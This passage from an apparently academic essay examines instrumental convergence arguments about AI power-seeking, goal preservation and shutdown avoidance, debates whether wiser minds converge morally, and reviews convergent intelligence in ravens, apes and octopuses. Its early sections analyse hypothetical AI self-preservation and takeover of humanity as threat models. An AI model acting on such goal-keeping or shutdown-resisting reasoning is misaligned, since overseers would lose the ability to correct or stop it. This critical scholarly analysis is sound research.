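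Sia is also biased toward keeping its desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between A and B, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose A. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes by its present standards, while changing them gives it a third. If we draw the values of the three outcomes independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three. Goal preservation is thus the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's analysis supports best. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

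The remaining bias is toward actions that allow more choices later, which fits the robot example. But an action that allows more choices can also be more dangerous. Suppose Sia can walk away or play a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same decision after each round it survives, up to three rounds. It can plan to walk away at once, after one round or after two, or to play all three. If Sia is equally likely to adopt each of these four plans, there is a 75 percent chance that it plays the first round.

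The roulette case also shows that Gallow's random desires are strange, because the value Sia places on one outcome gives no information about the value it places on a very similar one. Real goals are rarely like this. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one, and it would mostly want to stay alive to pursue that goal. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow responds to such objections by asking which distribution of desires the critic would use instead. That seems reasonable, because anyone who says that "most" goals favor survival needs some way of counting them.

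Gallow stresses that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked to choose a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, a small bias toward eliminating humans wouldn't make that the expected outcome. But a danger this serious can matter even if it isn't the expected outcome. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

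### When options can be ranked by power

Tarsney defines power differently, in terms of the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and how reliably it can do so. He too assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's goals, but he doesn't assume that its values for different outcomes are independent. He distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. When a random agent chooses between two positions, it may be at least as likely to choose the more powerful one as the other, strictly more likely to choose it, or choose it with probability 1.

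If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If the position improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as plenty of money or computing power might, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it. Survival fits this picture fairly well. Staying alive rarely takes away an option, because a dead agent can only do nothing, and a living agent can usually do that too. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it.

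These results are sound, but real choices usually involve giving something up. Tarsney proves that in such cases there may be no way to say which option offers more power. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent must choose between a veto and a boost. A veto lets it eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

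| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the veto so it can avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the boost. To predict which option an unknown agent will take, we need to know which kind of agent is more common, which is information about its goals.

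An agent's behavior is easier to predict when one of its options offers nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Whatever the agent wants, that option is better than a veto, a boost or nearly anything else. The agent might take large risks to get it if its other prospects are poor. By contrast, an AI surrounded by rivals of similar strength would have no such option, and seeking power could leave it much worse off. Knowing that power is useful would then be little help in predicting what the AI will do. How well instrumental convergence predicts behavior therefore depends partly on whether a single system could gain a decisive lead over everyone else.

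### From useful to catastrophic

Arguments about AI risk often go from "power is useful" to "AI will disempower humanity" in one step. Thorstad separates three claims in this argument: that power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them, that many intelligent agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue it to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

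The claim that power is useful is well supported. Bostrom's examples make it plausible, and Tarsney's results prove versions of it for idealized cases, though Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even this claim requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The evidence that agents will pursue power is weaker. The theorems of Turner and colleagues support it if we draw goals at random without favoring any outcome, and the bias toward further choices that Gallow finds supports a version of it, but neither result covers goals that somebody chose on purpose.

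None of the theorems establishes the catastrophic claim. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their result about shutdown is also compatible with good goals, since a robot that wants to save whales can't do so while it is off. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown matters mostly at a later stage of the argument. It would explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try.

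Bostrom argues that a modest goal can still lead to unlimited demands. Suppose an AI wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly, so it checks again, then builds better instruments to check once more. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the AI and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. This supports the catastrophic claim only for an agent that cares about nothing else. If the AI also cared even moderately about the people whose resources it was using, the harm to them would soon outweigh the tiny gain from another check.

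So a lot depends on whether advanced AI systems will have other values strong enough to restrain them. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because of the harm. This is weak evidence about how such a system would act, because *Agent-ValueBench* found striking differences between models' answers to questions and their behavior as agents. It does show that the model could recognize the problem with taking an instruction too literally, a problem that gives the paperclip maximizer no reason to act differently.

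An agent that seeks power need not take it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Their power would conflict only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way.

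## Moral reflection: would wiser minds agree on what is good?

The theorems about power concern means. The main reason to expect intelligent systems to share final goals as well is an argument about moral knowledge:

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would find out which ones.
3. Finding them out would move it to act on them.

If this argument is right, a machine with the goal of making paperclips and a machine with the goal of computing digits of pi would both end up pursuing whatever is worth pursuing. But the argument works only if all three premises are true. If the first has a 70 percent chance of being true, and each of the others has a 70 percent chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 34 percent.

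### Are there moral truths, and could a machine find them?

Moral antirealists deny premise 1, often because people have disagreed about morality for thousands of years. Realists reply that people also disagreed for a long time about the age of the Earth, even though there was a correct answer. They add that people agree about morality more than it seems. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* discusses a reply of this sort from the philosopher Michael Smith, who points out that entrenched agreements exist alongside the entrenched disagreements. It concludes that a historical trend toward agreement isn't enough to defend realism, because we also need to know how the agreement came about. For example, if two countries agree about marriage because one conquered the other, their agreement isn't evidence that they discovered a moral truth.

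Some critics accept that there are moral truths but deny premise 2. Skill at prediction and planning may not reveal what is good. Reasoning can expose contradictions in a set of values, but horrible values can be consistent. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

Defenders reply that nobody can see or touch mathematical truths either, and a superintelligence would certainly discover those. But the comparison is imperfect, because an engineer's false beliefs about arithmetic make bridges fall down, while Caligula's moral mistake never interferes with his plans. A better reason for hope is that humans may be bad at moral philosophy. Bostrom compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and a mind better suited to the work might settle questions that people never could.

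### Knowing what is good and caring about it

Premise 3 can fail even if the other two hold. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes the capacity to work out which moral principles to follow from the capacity to intend to follow them, and a machine might have only the first.

Philosophers disagree about how closely moral belief and motivation are connected. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. If they are right, premise 3 can easily fail. Internalists think a sincere moral belief always brings some motivation. Even if they are right, Bostrom notes, a stronger desire could outweigh that motivation.

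The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise a subtler problem in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will agree about what is good. If moral beliefs change what people want, people have a reason to avoid forming new ones. This may be why many of us dislike lectures about giving to charity. A paperclip maximizer would avoid studying ethics if it foresaw that doing so would turn it into a philanthropist. So internalism makes a machine less likely to look for moral truths, even though it makes the machine more likely to act on any it finds.

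Petersen replies that a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal is, because nobody can specify in advance everything that a complex goal covers. This looks impossible, because learning requires a standard of success, and that standard would then be the real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The machine adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together, and any of them can be revised.

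Software can be copied and split, so a machine that plans ahead has to treat its later versions and descendants as continuing its own project. Petersen argues that it should also treat its designers as part of that project, because they began it and their purposes help determine what the goal is. On this view, a machine that understood why people want paperclips would make useful ones. Petersen also sees no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's. A machine that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethics.

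Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size. The weakest step in his argument seems to be the one from understanding the designers' purposes to sharing them. A woman raised to run the family hotel can understand her parents' plan and still choose another career.

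### Why present agreement is weak evidence

It isn't clear that even people would agree on what is good. Forethought asks whether there will be "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", meaning that most people with power come to understand correctly what makes the future good and are strongly motivated to pursue it, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who would keep fighting poverty just as before after learning that another cause was better lacks this motivation. Forethought asks this about reasonably good conditions, in which nothing like extinction or an irreversible early decision has already ruled out the best futures.

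MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence on what is good is unlikely, although people already seem to agree on a lot. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people can share these instrumental goals while having different final goals. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. But with much better technology, the first might want to fill the world with uniformly blissful beings who have hardly any desires, which the second would consider a waste.

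People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far compared with what may become possible. Two people who start walking from the same spot are still close together after 10 meters, whatever directions they choose, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Technology could widen moral differences by letting people redesign their own minds or choose AI advisers with different personalities.

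Over the last few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and toward democracy and equal rights for women, but this may not show that moral reflection leads to agreement. Forethought argues that people with modern values will tend to think history has been moving in the right direction. The trend may also have causes that won't last, such as the economic advantages of liberal societies while human labor is valuable. And much of the progress happened because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude couldn't do either. The trend may not be worldwide. A footnote in *Convergence and Compromise* cites a study by Jackson and Medvedev, who found that Western countries and the rest of the world have grown further apart over the last forty years on questions such as divorce and euthanasia.

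A different hope is that great wealth will make people generous. Once they have everything they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good could determine how they spend the rest. But Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires, who have about $16 trillion between them, give away around $50 billion a year. That is about 6 percent of their income if their wealth earns 5 percent. Some people may also have selfish wishes that no amount of wealth would satisfy, such as owning as many galaxies as possible.

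### A random walk with and without a pull

In a simple model based on the walkers, moral views are points on a line, and two people start at the same point. At each step of reflection, each person independently moves a random distance left or right, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Variances of independent moves add, so after n steps each position has a variance of n, and the gap between the two people has a variance of 2n. The typical gap is the square root of that, √(2n).

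Now suppose each person is also pulled a tenth of the way back toward a fixed point before each random move. If a position has variance v, its variance after the next step is 0.81v + 1. The variance levels off at 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The gap between the two people then has a variance of about 10.5 and a typical size of about 3.2, however long they continue.

| Steps of reflection | Typical gap without a pull | Typical gap with a pull |
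|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 3.2 |

The pull matters even more when the starting points differ. Without a pull, two people who start 100 apart will typically still be about 100 apart after a hundred steps. With the pull, the original difference shrinks to about 0.5 after fifty steps, and almost all of the remaining gap comes from the random moves. Even a pull of 1 percent per step would eventually bring the typical gap down to about 10.

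But reflection produces agreement only if it pulls everyone toward the same point. If the two people are pulled toward points 20 apart, the typical gap between their views settles at about 20, and further reflection doesn't close it. Everyone might also converge on a mistaken view. A commenter on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay, suggests that a few people who seek the good could gradually influence everyone else. Moorhouse answers that bad views may spread more easily than good ones, even among people who are very good at abstract reasoning.

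The dispute is over whether anything would lead wiser minds to the same moral views. Moral truth could, if the arguments for the true views were clearly better than the arguments for any others. Antirealists who expect agreement need another explanation for it, and they usually point to human nature.

### Extrapolated human values

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, it would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, then act on the wishes they shared. This is meant to avoid making today's moral mistakes permanent. The proposal doesn't require moral realism, but it works only if these better-informed people agree on enough to guide the machine.

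Forethought doubts that wiser minds would agree closely if antirealism is true, because too many details would remain open. Even if everyone came to believe that only pleasure matters, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including ones no human has ever had, and on what kinds of brains or computers produce them most efficiently. The method of reflection also leaves room for choice. Someone might believe that equal suffering matters equally, that chickens suffer much as people do, and that factory farming is fine because chickens don't matter much. To be consistent, they have to give up at least one of these beliefs, but consistency doesn't determine which. One careful person might become a vegetarian, while another might decide that animal suffering matters less.

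Some antirealists reply that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want. Forethought compares this to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever, because reflection, like growing up, may change both people beyond recognition.

The essay's main argument is that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are moral truths. Any moral truths are probably strange enough that many people would not want to act on them, and without moral truths, nothing guides different people to exactly the same view. The argument is persuasive about exact agreement, which matters for Forethought's case because it assumes that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. It is less persuasive about rough agreement, since two people who want to end torture and disease share important final goals even if they would never agree on what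 to do with a distant galaxy.

### Agreement among humans, or among all evolved minds?

Forethought distinguishes three possibilities. Reflection might produce almost no agreement between beings who start with different preferences. It might lead humans to agree with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. Or it might lead a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AI systems to agree. Forethought finds the second possibility, which many people believe, less plausible than the other two, because shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to the same precise answer. Something about the world itself would have to produce that agreement, and it could then influence other minds too. This argument applies mainly to precise answers, since human nature might be enough for rough agreement among humans.

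Evolution might also give unrelated minds similar values without any moral truths. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) treats this as a separate way that AI and human values could come to match. Any species that lives in groups has problems with theft, cheating and violence, so its members might come to condemn them. But the shared rules might be only instrumental. A society that loved music above all and a society that loved silence could both ban theft because it makes cooperation harder, and still disagree about whether to build a concert hall. A machine that never had to live among equals might not need the rules.

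### Doing without agreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject the hope of eventual agreement as a basis for AI safety. They say that much of the field relies on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers who replaced that axiom got other consistent geometries, one of which describes the surface of a sphere better than Euclid's does. Leibo and colleagues think a theory of AI safety can similarly drop the axiom of convergence and treat disagreement as permanent.

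Leibo and colleagues think people disagree because their interests and ways of life differ, and only sometimes because someone is mistaken. For example, fairness can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank. People even differ over what counts as a good argument, and may rely on experiments, sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. Leibo and colleagues therefore want to ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a large, many-colored quilt, in which courts, customs and negotiation hold the patches together. A society can still condemn war crimes without claiming that the condemnation is a timeless truth.

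Their main evidence is that many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This is a good reason not to count on agreement soon, but it is weak evidence about what would happen under ideal conditions, which nobody has ever experienced. If people have reflected too little for their agreement to be strong evidence, the same is true of their disagreement. Whether wiser minds would agree depends on those minds, so choosing an axiom doesn't settle it. But institutions that work without agreement are useful whether or not wiser minds would agree.

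### Trade, threats and an estimate

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a good future may be possible without general agreement. If only a minority ends up with the right moral view and the motivation to act on it, that minority could trade with everyone else. Forethought considers minorities as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. If most people cared mainly about our own galaxy and the minority cared about the total amount of happiness anywhere, the majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the rest of the universe to the minority. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

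Such bargains are harder when both groups value every additional galaxy as much as the last and want to use the galaxies in incompatible ways. Two equally powerful groups would then each get about half of what they wanted, and a group with a millionth of the resources would get about a millionth. Some views that resemble each other are especially hard to combine. People who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than they have to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods.

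Threats are a bigger danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Groups might change their own goals to make such threats believable. Forethought considers a future in which 1 percent of all resources goes to carrying out threats and the other 99 percent does good. If good and bad things count equally, that future achieves 98 percent of the possible value (99 − 1). If bad things count a hundred times as much, it achieves −1 percent (99 − 100).

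Overall, MacAskill guesses that the future will be worth 5 to 10 percent of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1 percent. The figure is the average value of the future, weighted by probability and assuming that humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best future we could achieve. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls this average "Flourishing". It is not the chance that people will agree about morality or the chance of a near-perfect future.

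*No Easy Eutopia* measures a future's value by comparing it with gambles between the best future and near-term extinction. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 100, a future worth 10 is as good as a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. An average of 10 could mean that every likely future is worth about 10, or that one in ten is nearly perfect and the rest are nearly worthless.

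The estimate is sensitive to futures that are worse than extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model in *No Easy Eutopia* leaves out such futures because it multiplies factors that can never be negative. MacAskill also sets aside risks of enormous suffering when he says the average is comfortably above 1 percent. If there were a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 5 percent chance of one equally far below zero, and all other futures were worth nothing, counting the negative future would lower the average from 10 to 5 percent of the best future's value.

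## Crows, apes and octopuses: when intelligence evolves more than once

Evolution has produced clever animals several times from very different starting points, and crows, apes and octopuses are the best-known examples. The ancestors of birds and mammals split about 300 million years ago, and those of octopuses and vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. By comparison, humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about 6 million years ago. Any abilities or goals that these animals share but their common ancestors lacked are cases of convergence.

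### Ravens take an ape's test

The most direct comparison uses a set of tests that psychologists designed for chimpanzees, orangutans and small children. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the tests for eight ravens they had raised by hand from three weeks old. They tested the birds at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months (one dropped out during the second round) and compared the scores with earlier results from the two ape species.

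The ravens did nine physical tasks and six social ones. In one physical task, an experimenter hid food under one of three cups and then moved the cups around. In another, the experimenter shook an empty cup, which made no sound, and lifted a second cup without shaking it. The raven had to work out that the food was in the second cup. The social tasks tested, for example, whether a raven would look up when a person did, and whether it could tell which of two cups a person was trying to open. A raven chose a cup by pecking at it or pointing with its beak, where an ape would use its hand.

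The ravens matched the apes on quantities and on reading intentions. They were slightly worse at causal reasoning and communication, and clearly worse at keeping track of hidden food. The ravens did about as well at four months old as at sixteen. Pika and colleagues conclude that they were on a par with adult great apes except in spatial skills. The differences between kinds of task are less certain, because the test of whether the gap between species depended on the kind of task gave p = 0.059, which means chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about 6 percent of the time.

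The poor spatial scores are odd, since ravens hide food and find it again throughout their lives. The birds may have scored poorly because they saw the experimenter as a rival for the food. Four parrot species mostly did no better than chance on a version of the same tests, although parrots do well in many other experiments. The people who tested the parrots had not raised them, so the scores may partly reflect how well an animal gets on with its testers. Pika and colleagues also warn that eight birds can't represent a whole species, and that two animals can get the same score by different mental processes.

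### What evolved separately

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that apes and ravens evolved their shared abilities separately, because closer relatives of each lack them. Great apes, parrots and corvids (the crow family, which includes ravens and jays) can all search correctly for food that has traveled out of sight inside a container. Four species of lemur, which are primates like the apes, fail at this, and so do ring doves, which are birds like the crows. If apes and crows had inherited the ability from a common ancestor, many of that ancestor's other descendants must have lost it, so it is simpler to suppose that the ability evolved more than once.

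Reasoning about proportions shows a similar pattern. Suppose an animal must choose between hidden samples from two jars, one with 30 good tokens and 30 worthless ones, the other with 2 good and 18 worthless. The first jar is the better bet. Great apes and the kea, a New Zealand parrot, compare the proportions in such tests. Capuchin monkeys, which are much more closely related to apes than parrots are, seem to use a cruder rule. They avoid the jar with more worthless tokens, which would lead them to the wrong jar here.

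The argument works only if the animals fail because they lack the ability being tested. Apes learned to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap much faster once researchers let them pull the food instead of pushing it, so an animal may fail because of the apparatus. But lemurs seem to understand the hiding game, because they succeed when they can see the food move from one screen to the next.

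Some birds can plan ahead. New Caledonian crows can plan up to three steps ahead, taking one tool to the right place to get a second tool, which they use to get food. They managed this even when each part of the puzzle was out of sight of the others. Western scrub-jays store food in places where they are likely to find no food the next morning, whether or not they are hungry when they store it.

Octopuses are cephalopods, as are squid and cuttlefish. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use, navigation and problem-solving in cephalopods, and play in some octopuses. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) points to signs that both corvids and cephalopods remember past events and plan for future ones, but leaves open whether similar selection pressures produced these abilities in the two groups.

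The brains behind these abilities are very different. A mammal's cortex has six layers. The corresponding part of a bird's brain lacks these layers, although its wiring resembles that of the cortex in some ways. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms.

Learning from rewards, however, seems to be nearly universal among animals, and some deeper parts of the forebrain have much the same layout in birds and mammals. Evolution seems to have built similar abilities partly from components inherited from common ancestors, as with the eyes of squid and humans.

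### Cleverness without company

Ravens and apes both have complicated social lives, but most octopuses live alone. They typically have short lives, breed once and die, and their young get little or no care. Basava and colleagues also found reports of cannibalism for 21 of the 79 cephalopod species they studied, and hardly any information either way for the rest.

Octopuses and ravens can both work out how to get at food that is hard to reach, but only ravens benefit from allies. So problem-solving ability can converge without social motives such as loyalty or a wish for company. The contrast isn't absolute, since squid and cuttlefish, which are relatives of the octopus, signal to and even deceive each other when mating.

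Even similar social skills can serve different ends, as when birds take account of another bird's situation either to help it or to keep it from stealing. African gray parrots that can't exchange tokens for food will pass them to a partner that can, but rarely to one that can't. Western scrub-jays that have stolen from others move their own stores after another bird has been watching.

Crows, apes and octopuses all seek food, avoid injury and try to mate. Limpets and worms do too, so intelligence doesn't produce these goals. Animals that lacked them left few descendants, whether they were clever or not.

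### Three routes to a large brain

Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to grow. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of when they are worth the cost. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Larger brains are more costly, so extra size reduces an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing unless it brings some benefit.
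2. A larger brain can hold more useful knowledge, such as where to find food or how to avoid predators.
3. More useful knowledge helps an animal survive, have more offspring, or both.

One hypothesis is that brains evolve to acquire, store and manage knowledge, whatever it is about. An animal can get this knowledge by trial and error or by learning from others.

In the computer simulation, an animal's risk of dying before it can reproduce is

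risk = (b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

Here b is the size of the animal's brain, a is the amount it knows (never more than b), and λ measures how much knowledge helps it in its surroundings. An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25 percent risk of dying. If it fills its brain with knowledge, the risk falls to about 9 percent when λ is 1, and to about 3 percent when λ is 2. Knowledge also gives the animal a larger share of the next generation's births and lets its group grow.

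Animals that learn alone acquire, on average, a fixed fraction of what their brains can hold, whereas copying gives them a fixed fraction of what the animal they copy knows. Suppose an animal whose brain can hold 40 units of knowledge can fill half of it by trial and error, gaining 20 units. Copying with 90 percent accuracy would give it 27 units from a neighbor that knows 30, but only 9 from a neighbor that knows 10. Copying is better than learning alone only when others already know enough, so some animals have to make the discoveries first.

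Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated animals that started out learning alone and let them evolve for 200,000 generations. Under most settings, the animals kept learning mainly alone. Their brains usually stayed small, but some species evolved large ones. Basava and colleagues call this route to large brains the asocial brain hypothesis.

The cultural brain hypothesis covers species whose members learn mostly from each other. A larger group has more knowledge to copy, which makes a larger brain more useful, and the extra knowledge supports a larger group. In the simulation, the correlation between brain size and group size (where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match) was 0.72 among these species and 0.42 among those that learned mainly alone. Estimates for real primates range from 0.48 to 0.61.

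Under a narrow range of conditions, the process becomes self-reinforcing. Young animals learn from the most knowledgeable adults around them instead of only from their parents, so lucky discoveries spread and accumulate. This growing knowledge favors larger brains and longer childhoods, which allow still more knowledge to accumulate. Knowledge that builds up until no individual could reinvent it in a lifetime is called cumulative culture. According to the cumulative cultural brain hypothesis, cumulative culture explains the rapid growth of the human brain.

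One condition is accurate copying. If each generation learned 90 percent of what the previous one knew and added nothing, only about 35 percent would be left after ten generations. If each learned 99 percent, about 90 percent would be left. Another condition is that offspring come from many individuals. When a few individuals have most of the offspring, brains grow quickly at first, but the population loses the variation it needs to switch to social learning.

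According to *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, almost any skill can drive the coevolution of brains and culture if it is mentally demanding, requires accurate copying and helps its owner reproduce. So two species could both reach cumulative culture with very different traditions, one centered on hunting, say, and the other on attracting mates.

### A toy formula for brain size

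A toy formula, much simpler than the model of Muthukrishna and colleagues, shows the basic trade-off. Suppose a brain of size b brings a benefit of r√b and has a cost of cb. The square root means that each addition to the brain helps less than the one before. The net benefit, r√b − cb, is highest when the gain from slightly more brain, r/(2√b), equals its cost, c. This gives

best size = (r/2c)²

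With r = 4 and c = 1, the best size is 4, and the net benefit is 8 − 4 = 4. A brain of size 1 or 9 would give a net benefit of only 3. If the return r doubles to 8, the best size rises to 16, four times as large. If the cost c doubles instead, the best size falls to 1. The factor of four comes from the model's square root, so real brains needn't change by the same factor.

This formula gives two species the same best brain size if they have the same r and c, wherever the return comes from. One species might get its return by prying shellfish out of crevices and the other by keeping track of rivals, and the two may care about very different things.

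### Testing the idea on cephalopods

Basava and colleagues tested the asocial route in cephalopods. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a theory to fit the results. They expected larger brains in richer, more complex habitats, and a weak, absent or even negative link between brain size and social life. They searched 3,933 papers for data on the 79 species, out of roughly 820 living ones, that had usable measurements of adult brains. Their analysis adjusted for body size and for how closely the species are related, since sister species with similar brains are not independent evidence.

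The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations of brain size (on a logarithmic scale), a measure of how much brain size typically varies between species. The effect of depth is for an increase of one standard deviation in depth. Given the model and the data, each true effect has a 95 percent probability of lying within its interval.

| Feature of the species | Effect on brain size | 95 percent interval |
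|---|---|---|
| Lives on or near the seafloor, not in open water | +0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Lives in groups | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

By comparison, the effect of body size is about 0.75. Species that live on the seafloor or in shallow water tend to have larger brains, and these habitats generally offer more food and a greater variety of life. The interval for group living includes zero, so brain size has no clear link with social life. This result was similar among the 54 species of squid and cuttlefish alone, so solitary, large-brained octopuses don't explain the lack of a clear link.

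Basava and colleagues draw no causal conclusion. Rich habitats may favor larger brains, larger brains may allow animals to move into rich habitats, or both may be linked to some other trait. Data on living species aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

The habitat result is also weak evidence for the asocial route, because the model predicts larger brains in rich surroundings for social learners too. The prediction about social life is more distinctive, but it was so broad that only a clearly positive link would have counted against it. The study also classed species only as solitary or gregarious, and had too little data to firmly test the model's predictions about how long animals take to mature. Regardless of the statistics, large brains evolved in animals with hardly any lasting relationships, so a large brain can evolve without a rich social life.

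### When company does matter

Many biologists have thought that social life was the main reason for large brains, since an animal in a group has to keep track of friends, rivals and their relations with each other. Ravens are a good example. *Why are ravens smart?* (Bugnyar, 2023) draws on decades of observations, many from a wildlife park in the Austrian Alps where ravens steal food from the zoo animals. Most of these ravens have no breeding territory. Their feeding groups change members from week to week, but the birds have a clear rank order, form bonds, and remember former companions for years. They support each other in fights and break up other birds' friendly encounters.

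Bugnyar estimates that a raven can deal with the rank of at least 200 others, though it may sometimes judge rank from size or posture instead of memory. He also explains why social and ecological causes are hard to separate. Ravens often feed on carcasses, which are unpredictable and which predators or territorial pairs may defend. Teaming up helps ravens find the food and get access to it, so the need for food is one reason they are social.

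Comparisons between related birds provide evidence that both social life and food storage shape intelligence. Bastos and Taylor report that pinyon jays, which live in flocks of up to 500, are better than western scrub-jays, which live in small families, at inferring that A ranks above C when A ranks above B and B ranks above C. Corvids that store food do better on tests of spatial memory than those that don't, but the two groups do about equally well on a test involving color. This suggests that each way of life improves the skills it requires.

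Primates that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains, but one comparison found that eating fruit predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit provides more energy than leaves, and finding it requires a good memory for places. In some other animals, including reptiles and African mole-rats, solitary species have larger brains than social ones. Basava and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found a positive link between social life and cognition overall, but nearly all of those studies were of primates, other mammals and birds.

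Social life therefore seems to be one of several things that can make a large brain worth having. Octopuses are fairly intelligent without living in groups, which weakens the argument that group life would give all evolved minds similar values.

### How competition and accident drive species apart

Competition can make species more alike or less alike. Cephalopods and fish have long hunted and hidden from each other in the same waters, and they resemble each other in form and behavior. But fossils suggest that competition with marine vertebrates in the age of the dinosaurs also made cephalopods faster and pushed them into a wider range of habitats. New predators there favored camouflage and flexible behavior.

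The toy formula shows how competition can separate rivals. Suppose a reef offers a return of 12 to a species that has it to itself, and deep water offers 8. Two species that share the reef equally get 6 each, so individuals that can live in deep water do better, and one species may end up there. If a brain of a given size is the same burden to both, the best brain size for the reef species is (12/8)², or 2.25, times the best size for the deep-water species. Two species that once competed for the same food would then have different niches and brains, and probably different preferences.

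Historical accident matters as well. The sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs that evolved similar bodies all started with a backbone. Squid, which have no backbone, also hunt in open water but look very different. Trees have evolved many times among plants with internal vessels for carrying water, but those vessels seem to have evolved only once. So a feature can be almost inevitable once some earlier feature exists, and very unlikely without it.

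The similarities between crows, apes and octopuses may depend on earlier features in the same way. All three have neurons, probably inherited from a common ancestor. Their similarities are therefore evidence about what nervous systems tend to do, but it remains an open question whether they support laws for every kind of mind.

### The step that only humans took

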